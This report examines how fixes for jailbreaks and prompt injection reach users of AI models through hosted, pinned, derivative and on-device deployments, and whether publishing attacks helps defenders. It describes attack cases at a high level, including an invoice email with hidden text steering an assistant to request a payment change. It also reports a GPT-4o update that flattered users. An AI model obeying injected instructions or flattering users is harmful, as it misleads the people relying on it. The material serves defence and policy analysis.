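# Slow fixes for AI models: pinned versions, derivatives, on-device models and the case for publishing attacks

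## How AI models reach users, and why publishing an attack is thought to help defenders

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection in a network of simple processing units, and together the weights determine what the model produces for a given input. Developers set them through training, in which software repeatedly adjusts the weights to fit enormous collections of text, images and other data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can pay that, so most products that use AI run on a model that somebody else made.

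This dependence matters when someone finds a way to make a model do what its developer meant to prevent. The developer may fix the original model quickly while products built on it keep the weakness for months, or permanently. People who discover such weaknesses have to decide whether to publish them. A common argument for publishing is that it gets weaknesses fixed, but slow fixes put that argument in doubt.

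### From developer to user

A hosted model is one whose developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets others use the model remotely. Customers never hold the weights. Ordinary users reach the model through a website or an app, while companies use an application programming interface (API), a channel through which their software sends questions to the servers and receives the model's answers.

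Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or DeepSeek's R1, and run it without further contact with the developer. Running a model costs far less than making one. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between 1.7 and 3.4 million dollars to train, while the two chips needed to hold it rented for about four dollars an hour. Publication is also irreversible, because a download site can take a model down, as Bengio and colleagues note, but nobody can recall the copies people already have.

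A model can also change after its first training. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical notes or texts in a minority language, and produces a new set of weights. Some hosts let customers fine-tune through the API. Anyone with the skill and hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish the new weights for others to build on.

The upstream developer is the organisation that trains and releases the original model. A downstream deployer is a person or company that builds a product on someone else's model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a company whose customer service chatbot runs on another company's AI system. The deployer typically adds its own instructions and perhaps filters, and connects the model to things like a mailbox or a customer database. The user is the customer who types a question into the chatbot, and may not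 know which model is answering. Some chains are longer. For example, one firm might fine-tune an open-weight model, a second build an app on the result, and a third install the app for its staff. Seger and colleagues point out that models and products further down the chain inherit the original model's vulnerabilities along with its abilities.

### Misuse attacks and attacks on users

Here, an attack is a reproducible way to make a model, or an application built on it, do something its makers meant to prevent. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and often add filters around them. The best-known kind of attack is the jailbreak, a way of wording or arranging a request to get past these safeguards. Some jailbreaks work for a single topic, while universal jailbreaks work consistently across many kinds of harmful request.

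Most jailbreaks serve misuse attacks, in which the attacker is the person using the model, wants help that it should refuse, and harms third parties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more ordinary abuse of its Claude models, involving a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud the people who used the apps.

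In an attack on users, by contrast, the attacker is an outsider and the victim is the person relying on the AI application. The usual method is prompt injection. An application often gives the model its own instructions along with outside material, such as an email or a web page, and an attacker who controls that material can plant instructions in it. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports a case from the security company Barracuda in which an invoice email contained hidden text telling the recipient's AI assistant to add an urgent task to its summary, namely to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who acted on that summary would have wired money to the attacker without asking the assistant for anything improper.

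The difference affects who wants a fix. The employee's firm would gladly have an assistant that ignores hidden instructions, but someone using a model to plan a bombing would rather keep the version that can be persuaded to help.

### Where the case for publishing comes from

Computer security researchers were publishing the flaws they found long before language models existed. They commonly warn the program's maker first, allow some time for a patch (a small update that removes the flaw), and then tell the public. AI researchers have borrowed both the practice and its vocabulary. In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Critics also drew on computer security to argue against withholding the models, because malicious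 actors would build such models anyway and defenders needed to study them.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute see a place for schemes that reward people for reporting ways around AI safeguards, modelled on vulnerability disclosure in ordinary software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to adopt the coordinated disclosure that cybersecurity developed from the late 1980s. Researchers would report a jailbreak privately, wait out a limited embargo, and then describe their work at a high level while keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. This proposal assumes that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak.

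Researchers also release attacks so that others can test defences. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) offers a collection of successful attack prompts on request, arguing that nobody can measure a defence against adaptive attackers without adaptive attacks to test it on. Of the attacks that defeated a defended version of Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, only 7 per cent also worked on Llama behind the same defence when the researchers replayed them once. That is reassuring for people who run Llama, but the attacks will keep working on the same Qwen model behind the same defence until the model or the defence changes.

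### What decides whether disclosure helps

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give the most systematic treatment of the borrowed argument in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask whether releasing a piece of knowledge increases or reduces harm from misuse on balance. They leave out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a finding that release increases harm from misuse is not by itself a sufficient reason for secrecy.

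Shevlane and Dafoe name two factors that affect how much publication helps attackers. The first is counterfactual possession, the chance that attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. Researchers often add that another group would soon have published the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe refuse to count this, and tell researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to take. The second factor is attackers' capacity to absorb and apply published research. This depends on whether they read and understand it, how much else they need before they can act on it, and how easily they can turn knowledge meant for defence into a better attack.

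Publication therefore gives the most help to people who can use a method but could not have found it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made exploit code extends this range to less skilled people, because running it takes little expertise. A jailbreak prompt that can be pasted into a chat window should have the same effect.

On the defender's side there are five factors:

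1. Counterfactual possession: would defenders have found the weakness, or known about the danger, anyway?
2. Absorption and application: can they make use of what they read?
3. Resources for finding solutions: how many additional people or organisations will work on a defence because of the publication?
4. Availability of effective solutions: does a good defence exist, or does the weakness lie in the fundamentals of the system?
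5. Difficulty of propagating a solution: once a defence exists, what does it take to get it to everyone who needs it?

The difficulty of propagating a fix depends on who has to act (centralisation) and how readily they will do it (adoption). A website's owner can protect every visitor by changing its code in one place, whereas other fixes require many people to act. Updating a program may be easy for them, but replacing a lock costs money, and changing a social arrangement can be much harder. A fix that depends on millions of people can still spread if each person has little enough to do.

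Central control does not guarantee a quick fix either. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a researcher's attack on users of the Grok chatbot still extracted personal data when it became public in August, although the chatbot's maker had known about it since June. Grok is a hosted service, so the delay was not due to users failing to install an update.

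Propagation comes last on the list but deserves more attention than that suggests. Even if defenders learn of a weakness, assign people to it and develop a sound fix, they protect only the users the fix reaches. Attackers can benefit from the publication before any of these steps is complete.

### Software patches and social habits

With these factors Shevlane and Dafoe explain why openness has often served computer security well. Programmers can often write a patch in a matter of weeks, and the patch removes the flaw entirely. It then spreads with little effort, because downloaded programs often update themselves over the internet and a corrected website takes effect at once. Attackers, for their part, have a fair chance of finding software flaws unaided, so publication gives them less. All this makes a reasonable case for disclosure, at least after the maker has had time to prepare the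 patch. (How well the description fits real software is another matter, and Seger and colleagues note that users of open-source software more often than not fail to install patches.)

Physical locks are slower to fix than software. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a method for deriving a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The only simple countermeasure was to give up master keys, and someone would have had to replace the locks by hand in each building. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, but Blaze had followed the norms of computer security, where fixes can be sent over a network.

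Shevlane and Dafoe think much misuse of AI is even harder to defend against because it exploits how people ordinarily deal with each other. Their example is a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The "vulnerability" was people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful, deeply ingrained and impossible to patch. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it could mean monitoring calls and raising false alarms about genuine ones. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than it does with computer security research.

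### When the weakness is in the model

A jailbreak or a prompt injection targets software, which its maker can change, whereas the faked telephone call used AI to exploit a human habit. A swindler with a jailbroken model may then exploit somebody's trust in a familiar voice, but a developer who blocks the jailbreak acts before that trust comes into play. An attack on a model therefore looks much more like the software flaw than the social one, and there is a stronger case for applying the old argument for disclosure to it.

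Publishing an attack can help defenders only if good fixes exist and spread. People disagree about whether such fixes exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report Google's position that jailbreaks need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but they dispute it, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

The outlook is worse for prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can remove the cause of SQL injection by keeping data and commands strictly separate. A language model has no such separation, because it receives one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully remove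 the weakness. Developers can make attacks fail more often and limit the damage when they succeed, so a "fix" to a model is often weaker than a patch to a program.

Even an imperfect fix helps those who get it, and who gets it depends on how the model reaches its users. Bengio and colleagues write that hosts can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update. Seger and colleagues, who apply Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to open models, say that people may not update for familiar reasons, such as not knowing that their version is out of date or finding that the new one does not work with their other software. They add that safety updates to models often remove abilities, which ordinary patches rarely do. Someone who uses an image generator to make nude art therefore has a reason to keep the old version, even without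 bad intentions.

In a post for Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, Willis (2025) describes two delays in getting fixes to users. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and the user installing it. The upstream patch gap comes earlier, when the upstream supplier has a fix but the companies that depend on it have not yet built it into their products. His team encountered this second delay in its work on chips and their drivers, where the maker of a component can correct a flaw that remains in the finished device. Willis writes that, for the user, the flaw is fixed only when the update is on the device.

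Both terms also apply to AI. Suppose a developer releases a corrected model on 1 March, the company behind a tutoring app builds it in on 1 June, and a school installs the new app on 1 September. The upstream patch gap is three months, and the whole patch gap, counted from the developer's release, is six. Pupils at the school use the uncorrected model until September. If the attack became public on 1 March, because the developer had its fix ready and the embargo had run out, it would still work at the school for six months after publication.

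In computer security, disclosing a weakness informs attackers along with everyone else, but in return the weakness gets fixed. How does the case for publishing an attack on an AI model change when the fix arrives late or never?

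## What counts as a fix to a model, and which deployments it reaches

A fix to a model is any change that stops a known attack or makes it succeed less often. The change may be to the weights or to something around them, such as the filter that checks a user's request, and the underlying weakness may remain. Programmers expect a software patch to end the problem. If a program crashes on overlong file names, a patch that checks the length prevents the crash on every computer that installs it. A model has no single line of code to correct, because billions of weights together produce its tendency to refuse or comply.

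### Lower success rates

Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Suppose a fix cuts that rate from 60 to 6 per cent. An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts still has a 71 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94²⁰). The value of the fix therefore depends on how much effort or money each attempt takes and whether anything stops the attacker from trying again. Anthropic describes its own filters as substantially increasing the time and skill an attacker needs.

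Published attack success rates also tend to be too low, because the prompts in a fixed test set do not adapt to the defence as real attackers do. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible" for any model.

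### New weights

Only someone who holds the weights can change them. For a hosted model that is the developer, who retrains the model, tests it again and releases it as a new version. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that major versions typically appeared once or twice a year. Releases have since become more frequent. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of the company's most capable models, dates Claude Fable 5 to 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 to 31 August and Fable 5.2 to 9 November. These releases were ten to twelve weeks apart, which is still a long wait if an attack is already public.

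Restoring old weights is much faster than training new ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Restoring the earlier version worked because the update had introduced the fault, but it would not help against an attack that also works on the earlier version.

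Training a model to refuse more can make it refuse harmless requests too, and the developer can correct this in the weights only by releasing another version. The advantage of a fix in the weights is that anyone who runs the new version has it, on any machine, without also running a filter.

### Instructions and code around the model

The system prompt consists of written instructions that an application places before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. Whoever writes it can change it within minutes. OpenAI first responded to the flattery by altering ChatGPT's system prompt, and Willison (2025) compared the old and new texts.

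Written instructions are easy to add but weak. Arif and colleagues added "Generate safe responses" to several open-weight models, which reduced toxic output only marginally. Instructions that respond to a particular attack can do better. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied an online game from 2023 and 2024 in which players wrote instructions to make a language model guard a virtual bank account, and tried to talk their way into other players' accounts. Each player could read a log of every attack on their own account. Players who returned within a week of a breach changed their defence in 78 per cent of cases. The success rate of similar attacks against them then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders, so many presumably still worked. The log also gave players attacks to copy: of those that had beaten them, they used 10 per cent against somebody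 else within a week.

A fix can also change the ordinary code that runs the model or connects it to other systems. Suppose an email assistant can both summarise and send messages. If the deployer removes its ability to send mail, no hidden instruction can make it forward a confidential file by email, however the model interprets that instruction. This fully prevents that one harm and takes as long as any other software update, but the assistant can no longer send the messages its user wants to send.

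### Classifiers

A classifier here is an additional AI system that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever looks harmful. The host usually runs it, although a deployer can add another. The host can replace its classifier without changing the model.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), staff first write a "constitution" that separates prohibited uses from permissible ones. They use it to generate artificial examples of each, then train language models to tell the two apart. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that the first version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in tests on 5,000 real conversations. That version also needed 23 per cent more computation.

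In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both costs by checking in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model already computes as it writes. If ψ stands for those numbers, the probe estimates the probability of harm as σ(W·ψ + b), where W and b are learned in training and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This takes almost no extra computation. About 5.5 per cent of traffic scores high enough to go to the second stage, where a separate classifier reads the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

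In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries for refusal. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts trying to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious vulnerability, an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that worked on all eight. Paid testers had also found none in an earlier two-stage version, but experts outside the programme later found some with substantial effort and automated tools, so the newer system's results may also depend partly on who tested it.

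Anthropic had to replace a classifier under pressure in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The host can reduce this disruption by sending blocked requests to a weaker model, here Claude Opus 4.8, so that users still get an answer. It can also tune the filter later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology queries diverted this way by about 85 per cent.

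### Adapting a classifier to a new attack

Developers can also prepare to adapt quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender can learn from a single example of each type of attack. They had a language model write about a thousand imitations of each type, then trained an input filter on these and on harmless requests. Averaged over three target models, the filter cut the success rate of the same types of attack by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of variants it had not seen by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Anthropic adopted the method in 2025, aiming to strengthen its classifiers "within days to weeks" of discovering a jailbreak.

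*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster process at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that sells a filter for AI applications. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Software then generates about 4,000 training examples (five hours), checks them and selects the most useful (three hours), and retrains the filter (six hours). The whole process takes 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs another round of correction. It took 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The other was an attack in a language for which the software could not generate good examples.

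Improving a filter can reduce the number of harmless requests it blocks. On requests for help with gambling, Sangfor's original filter caught 43 per cent of the harmful ones and blocked 18 per cent of the harmless ones. After retraining, it caught 99 per cent of the harmful ones and blocked 1.5 per cent of the harmless ones. On role-play requests, the original filter already caught 97 per cent of the harmful ones, but only by also blocking two thirds of the harmless ones. Retraining cut that share to below 2 per cent.

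These times start when staff confirm a threat, so they exclude the time the attack was in use before anyone noticed. The test prompts came from recorded traffic and reproductions of published attacks, and did not adapt to the retrained filter. The process handles only single requests or exchanges, not attacks spread over a longer conversation.

Publication can help defenders notice an attack sooner. Sangfor's staff look for new techniques in recent research papers and on security forums. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that automatically searches for newly published jailbreak research, weekly or monthly as its operator chooses, and adds the new strategies to its knowledge base. Defenders with a system like this can turn a published attack into a fix with little human work.

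### Add-on patches

Someone has to run a filter alongside the model. Arif and colleagues propose a patch for customers who run a model themselves and cannot wait for its next version. The developer trains a small block of numbers, equivalent to 50 extra units of text, and the customer's software places it in front of every input. The model's weights don't change. In the version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights, the patch increases the number of weights by 0.003 per cent.

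To train the patch, the developer needs a safer model for it to imitate. The patch first learns to reproduce that model's answers, and then to prefer them to the original model's unsafe ones. On Llama 2, the patch reduced toxicity by 69 per cent and slowed the model by 2.5 per cent. An adapter, a larger add-on that works inside the model's layers, reduced toxicity by 73 per cent, but it added 200 times as many parameters and slowed the model by 24 per cent. In a separate test with 320 harmful requests, patched models complied about as rarely as the safer models they imitated. The models in this test were compressed versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral, of the kind people run on modest hardware.

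Unlike software patches, these patches combine badly. With a patch against toxic language, 43 per cent of difficult test prompts still produced toxic output. When Arif and colleagues averaged that patch with another against gender bias, the figure returned to 100 per cent, the same as with no patch. Training a single patch on one problem and then the other reduced it to 58 per cent. A developer with several weaknesses to fix would therefore have to retrain and redistribute a combined patch each time. The researchers present the method as a stopgap between releases that complements retraining the whole model.

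Someone who wants to misuse the model can leave out the patch, since it sits in front of the model and takes no skill to remove.

### Suspending accounts and models

A host that catches someone misusing a model can suspend the account. This takes effect immediately and doesn't affect other users, but the attack still works from any other account, including a new one opened by the same person. The host also has to notice the misuse, and some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives this as its reason for keeping traffic to its most capable models for at least 30 days.

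Suspending the model itself stops every attack on it, along with every legitimate use. On 12 June 2026, after learning of the Amazon researchers' report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone that day and kept it off until 1 July. Permanent retirement has the same effect on hosted copies, but providers schedule it long in advance. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives June 2027 as the earliest retirement date for that model on Amazon's cloud.

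### Which deployments each fix reaches

The table compares these fixes across four kinds of deployment. A current hosted deployment follows the provider's newest version, while a pinned one stays on a particular snapshot. A derivative run elsewhere is a modified copy on someone else's servers. An on-device model runs on the user's phone, computer or other device.

| Fix | Hosted and current | Hosted and pinned | Derivative run elsewhere | On-device |
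|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | When the provider switches versions | Only when the deployer changes version | Only if its maker rebuilds it from the new weights | Only when an update replaces the model file |
| Provider's system prompt | Where the application uses it | Where the application uses it | No | Only through an update |
| Host's classifier | At once | At once, if the host applies it to that snapshot | No; the new operator must run one | No, unless the product includes one and updates it |
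| Host's code | At once | At once | No; the new operator must change its own | Only through an update |
| Add-on patch | If the host installs it | If the host installs one made for that snapshot | If the operator installs a suitable one | Only through an update |
| Account suspension | Stops that account | Stops that account | No | No, if the model works without an account |
| Suspension or retirement of the model | Stops all use | Stops all use once it covers that snapshot | No | No |

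The main difference, between the first row and the third, is that a weight-level fix protects only users who change version, whereas a service-side fix can protect users of a pinned snapshot at once. The pupils with the tutoring app had to wait months for the corrected model of 1 March. If their app had instead used a January snapshot of a hosted model, and the host had put a new classifier in front of that snapshot on 1 March, they would have had the fix that day, even if the app's maker didn't know about it. Fable 5's customers were in this position in July, when the model came back under the same name with a different classifier around it.

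The host has to choose to extend the fix, however. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and several other models could identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. It still sent the requests that Fable 5's new classifier blocked to Opus 4.8, because it considered the behaviour routine defensive work and had deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards stricter. An application pinned to an older model may therefore lack a filter that its provider already runs for a newer one.

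How easily a classifier moves between models depends on its design. One that reads only text can move easily, and Anthropic tested its 2025 classifiers around Claude Sonnet 3.7 before launching them with Claude Opus 4. A probe works on the internal activations of one particular model, so a provider that wants to use the cheaper two-stage system on ten snapshots would have to train and check a probe for each.

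### When a reseller runs the model

Many companies use hosted models through a cloud reseller, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. If the reseller does not run the developer's new filter, the fix reaches none of the reseller's customers, whether or not they pin a version. The model may look exactly the same from the application's side.

Anthropic's real-time filters appear to cover its models on other companies' platforms too. Anthropic's 2025 report describes the filters as consistent across those platforms. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* distinguishes Google's own filter from those that come with Anthropic's models. Google's filter looks for suspected child sexual abuse material and checks only the images in a request, so it could not replace Anthropic's filters if they were missing.

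New attacks are harder to notice when customers use a model through a reseller. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its monitoring and rapid response differed somewhat between platforms. According to InfoQ (2026), customers' data for every model on Bedrock before Fable 5 stayed inside Amazon's systems, and the model's developer never saw it. A filter could block attacks that Anthropic already knew, but Anthropic could not search that traffic for new ones. Fable 5 came with a requirement to share data for this purpose, which applies on every platform that offers the model. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption from data retention, but the real-time classifiers still run. Older models keep their previous arrangements, so a deployer that stays on one through a reseller may have the filter without the monitoring that would help to improve it.

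When other companies run an open-weight model, its developer can't filter their traffic, because that traffic doesn't pass through the developer's servers. A company that sells access to such a model can install its own filter, but it then has to keep that filter current. Ming and colleagues compared eight openly available filters with Sangfor's on six new threats, and all eight scored lower on every threat. Sangfor had retrained its filter for those six threats, and a company using a downloaded filter would have to do such retraining itself.

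### When the deployer has replaced the system prompt

A fix in a system prompt reaches only the applications that use that prompt. OpenAI's first remedy for the flattering model was a change to ChatGPT's instructions. That change would not have helped a company that used the same model through the API with its own system prompt. Similarly, a fix to a developer's recommended prompt does not reach a deployer that has already rewritten the prompt to suit a bank or a school. A deployer can therefore run the newest version of a model and still lack the fix.

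A host can get around the problem by adding instructions while the model is running. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a probable attempt to generate spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt for that exchange. The host does this on its own servers, so the addition can reach a deployer who wrote the rest of the prompt. The added instructions may still work less well with that deployer's prompt than in the developer's tests. Neumann and Singh's *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* describes how instructions and filters from developers, deployers and users can reinforce, alter or contradict one another.

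The deployer could also copy the fix into its own prompt, as the players in the bank-account game did after a breach, when they could see the attack. Neumann and Singh observe that each party in an AI supply chain can generally see only the components it manages, so a developer may not know that a customer has replaced the prompt, and the customer may not know that the original has changed.

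## Pinned versions of hosted models

An application that uses a hosted model names the model in every request. The name its programmers choose determines whether the application gets new weights automatically or only after somebody edits the code.

### Snapshots and aliases

Providers release a hosted model as a series of snapshots, each with its own name. Many names end in a date, so gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is the version of GPT-4o from 6 August 2024. Some of Anthropic's recent models have only a version number, as in claude-opus-4-8. A shorter name, such as gpt-4o, is an alias that the provider can switch from one snapshot to another. To avoid these switches, programmers can pin an application by writing a snapshot's full name in their code. The application then stays on that snapshot until they change the name or the provider stops serving it.

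An alias doesn't always lead to the newest snapshot. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) compared the technical labels that OpenAI's servers attached to answers in the spring of 2026. Most of the labels observed for the alias gpt-4o also appeared for the August 2024 snapshot, and none appeared for the November 2024 snapshot. This fits OpenAI's documentation, according to which the alias led to the August version.

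Aliases also stay within one generation of models. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of models it is withdrawing, shows the alias o1 beside a single snapshot from December 2024 and gives both the same shutdown date, 23 October 2026. The alias never pointed to o3 or GPT-5. Anthropic's numbered releases work similarly. The company's *Model deprecations* lists Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 as separate, active models, so an application set to use Fable 5 in June still gets Fable 5 in December. If a developer releases better weights under a new name, an application gets them only when its programmers change the name it uses, even if they never meant to pin a version.

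### Why deployers pin

A new model can be better on average and still break a product. Suppose an accounting firm uses a model to copy dates from invoices into a database that accepts only the format 2026-03-01. Its programmers adjusted the prompt until the old model got this right every time. The new model might read invoices more accurately but sometimes write "1 March 2026", which makes the import fail.

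The new model may also reject settings that the old one accepted, such as a limit on answer length. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of how programmers replaced withdrawn models, found that 7.5 per cent of the changes included a mention of adjustments to settings like these. Only 4.5 per cent included a mention of a set of tests that could show whether the new model did the old one's job. Without such tests, a deployer learns about the differences from its customers, which is a good reason to put off the change.

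Some deployers want to keep a model because they like how it behaves. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in one 2026 thread asks the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there is a "genuine behavioral replacement", and a user in another warns that losing an image model may spoil the visual identity of a game. Researchers pin versions so that others can check their results. For example, if they report that a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests, they want others to be able to test the same model.

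FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, includes *Model Version Pinning* in its catalogue of controls. The control requires applications in live use to name an explicit version in every request to a model. It guards against "model version drift", in which a provider's update changes the model's behaviour and causes a system that its owner tested with the old version to fail or become insecure. A bank that follows the control pins its models for security, but will then receive any fix in the weights late.

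The value of that trade depends on what updates usually contain. The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* (2025), published on the OECD's AI policy site, analysed 143 changelogs (developers' notes on what an update changed) from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, dated October 2023 to January 2025. It found that 61.1 per cent of the updates could raise systemic risk, for example by adding features or abilities, and 4.8 per cent, or about seven, focused on safety and security.

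These figures support the bank's caution only in part. The Future Society counted the potential for harm, including harm from wider availability, but putting a model on more phones doesn't make it easier to jailbreak. An update that mainly adds abilities may also resist attacks better, even if the changelog says little about it. The sample also ends before Anthropic introduced its classifiers. Still, a deployer reading those changelogs would rarely have found a reason to update quickly, whereas makers of ordinary software commonly label their security updates.

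### How long providers keep old versions

Anthropic says it retires old models because they occupy computers that could serve new ones. Providers normally announce the retirement date in advance, a step they call deprecation. The model works as before until that date, after which requests to it return an error.

Cloud resellers may set their own dates. Microsoft closes a model to new customers 12 months after launch and retires it after 18. The table lists the main rules as of late 2026, with Google's taken from Kim's summary.

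| Provider | Earliest or planned retirement | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No general minimum age | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | Usually not before one year after release | 60 days |
| Google | For Gemini 2.0, not before one year after release; exact date fixed later | At least 2 weeks for previews |
| Microsoft | 18 months after launch | Date available from launch |

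OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to retire a model sooner for reasons of safety, security or compliance.

A model's retirement date can depend on where the customer bought access. Anthropic's dates cover its own API and Microsoft Foundry, but Amazon sets the dates for Bedrock, and Google sets them for the Claude service it runs itself. OpenAI is removing the first GPT-5 snapshot, released in August 2025, from its API on 11 December 2026. Under Microsoft's 18-month rule, a model launched that same month would last until February 2027.

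According to trackers cited by Kim, models now last 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. The providers' own lists show longer lifespans. The six Claude models that Anthropic lists as retired lasted 12 to 25 months, counting from the dates in their names. OpenAI kept the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o available for more than two years, and a June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 for more than three. Both companies call a model "legacy" when it still answers requests but will get no more updates. An application can therefore depend for months on a model that its developer has stopped improving, although the companies' definitions don't specify whether the filters around it continue to improve.

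People who use a provider's own chatbot have much less say, though a provider can reverse a retirement if enough customers object. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change to the API for the time being. It had withdrawn GPT-4o once before, when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back after some paying users asked for more time and said they preferred it.

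### What Kim found about late migrations

Kim's study is the first large measurement of how application makers respond when a model they depend on is withdrawn. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for commits (recorded changes to code) whose messages combined the name of a withdrawn model with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate". Kim found 22,555 such commits in 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026, and matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. To study timing, Kim used the 3,933 of these that concerned models already shut down.

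A commit message can mention a retired model even if the commit doesn't move away from it, so two people independently read a sample of 300 matched commits. They judged that only 62 per cent moved away from the model. Most of the others updated lists or documentation, or moved towards the model. Kim corrected the overall shares accordingly.

After this correction, an estimated 82 per cent of migrations came after the shutdown date (95 per cent confidence interval, 79 to 84). Without the correction, the median commit came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the changes made after shutdown, only 9 per cent came within a week and 55 per cent within three months.

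Not all of these projects were broken in the meantime. Among the genuine late migrations in the sample, the readers classed 40 per cent as repairs to a working product, 45 per cent as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14 per cent as tidying of model lists. Some projects had probably stopped using the model before it shut down, or were not in active use.

Other projects failed without their makers noticing. One dog-breed identification app returned "Golden Retriever" every time because its code replaced the retired model's error message with a fixed reply. Such silent failures made up 8 per cent of the genuine migrations.

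None of the usual signs of a well-run project was associated with earlier migration. Popular projects were as late as obscure ones. Projects that already sent their requests through an intermediate layer of code, which makes it easier to switch models, made 70 per cent of their migrations after shutdown, against 72 per cent for projects without one (both figures before correction). Having been through a retirement before didn't help much either. Among 85 projects that went through at least two, the share of late migrations was 73 per cent both the first time and afterwards. These projects did make repairs faster in later retirements, at a median of 22 days after shutdown compared with 45 the first time, but 85 projects are too few to rule out a modest improvement in the late share.

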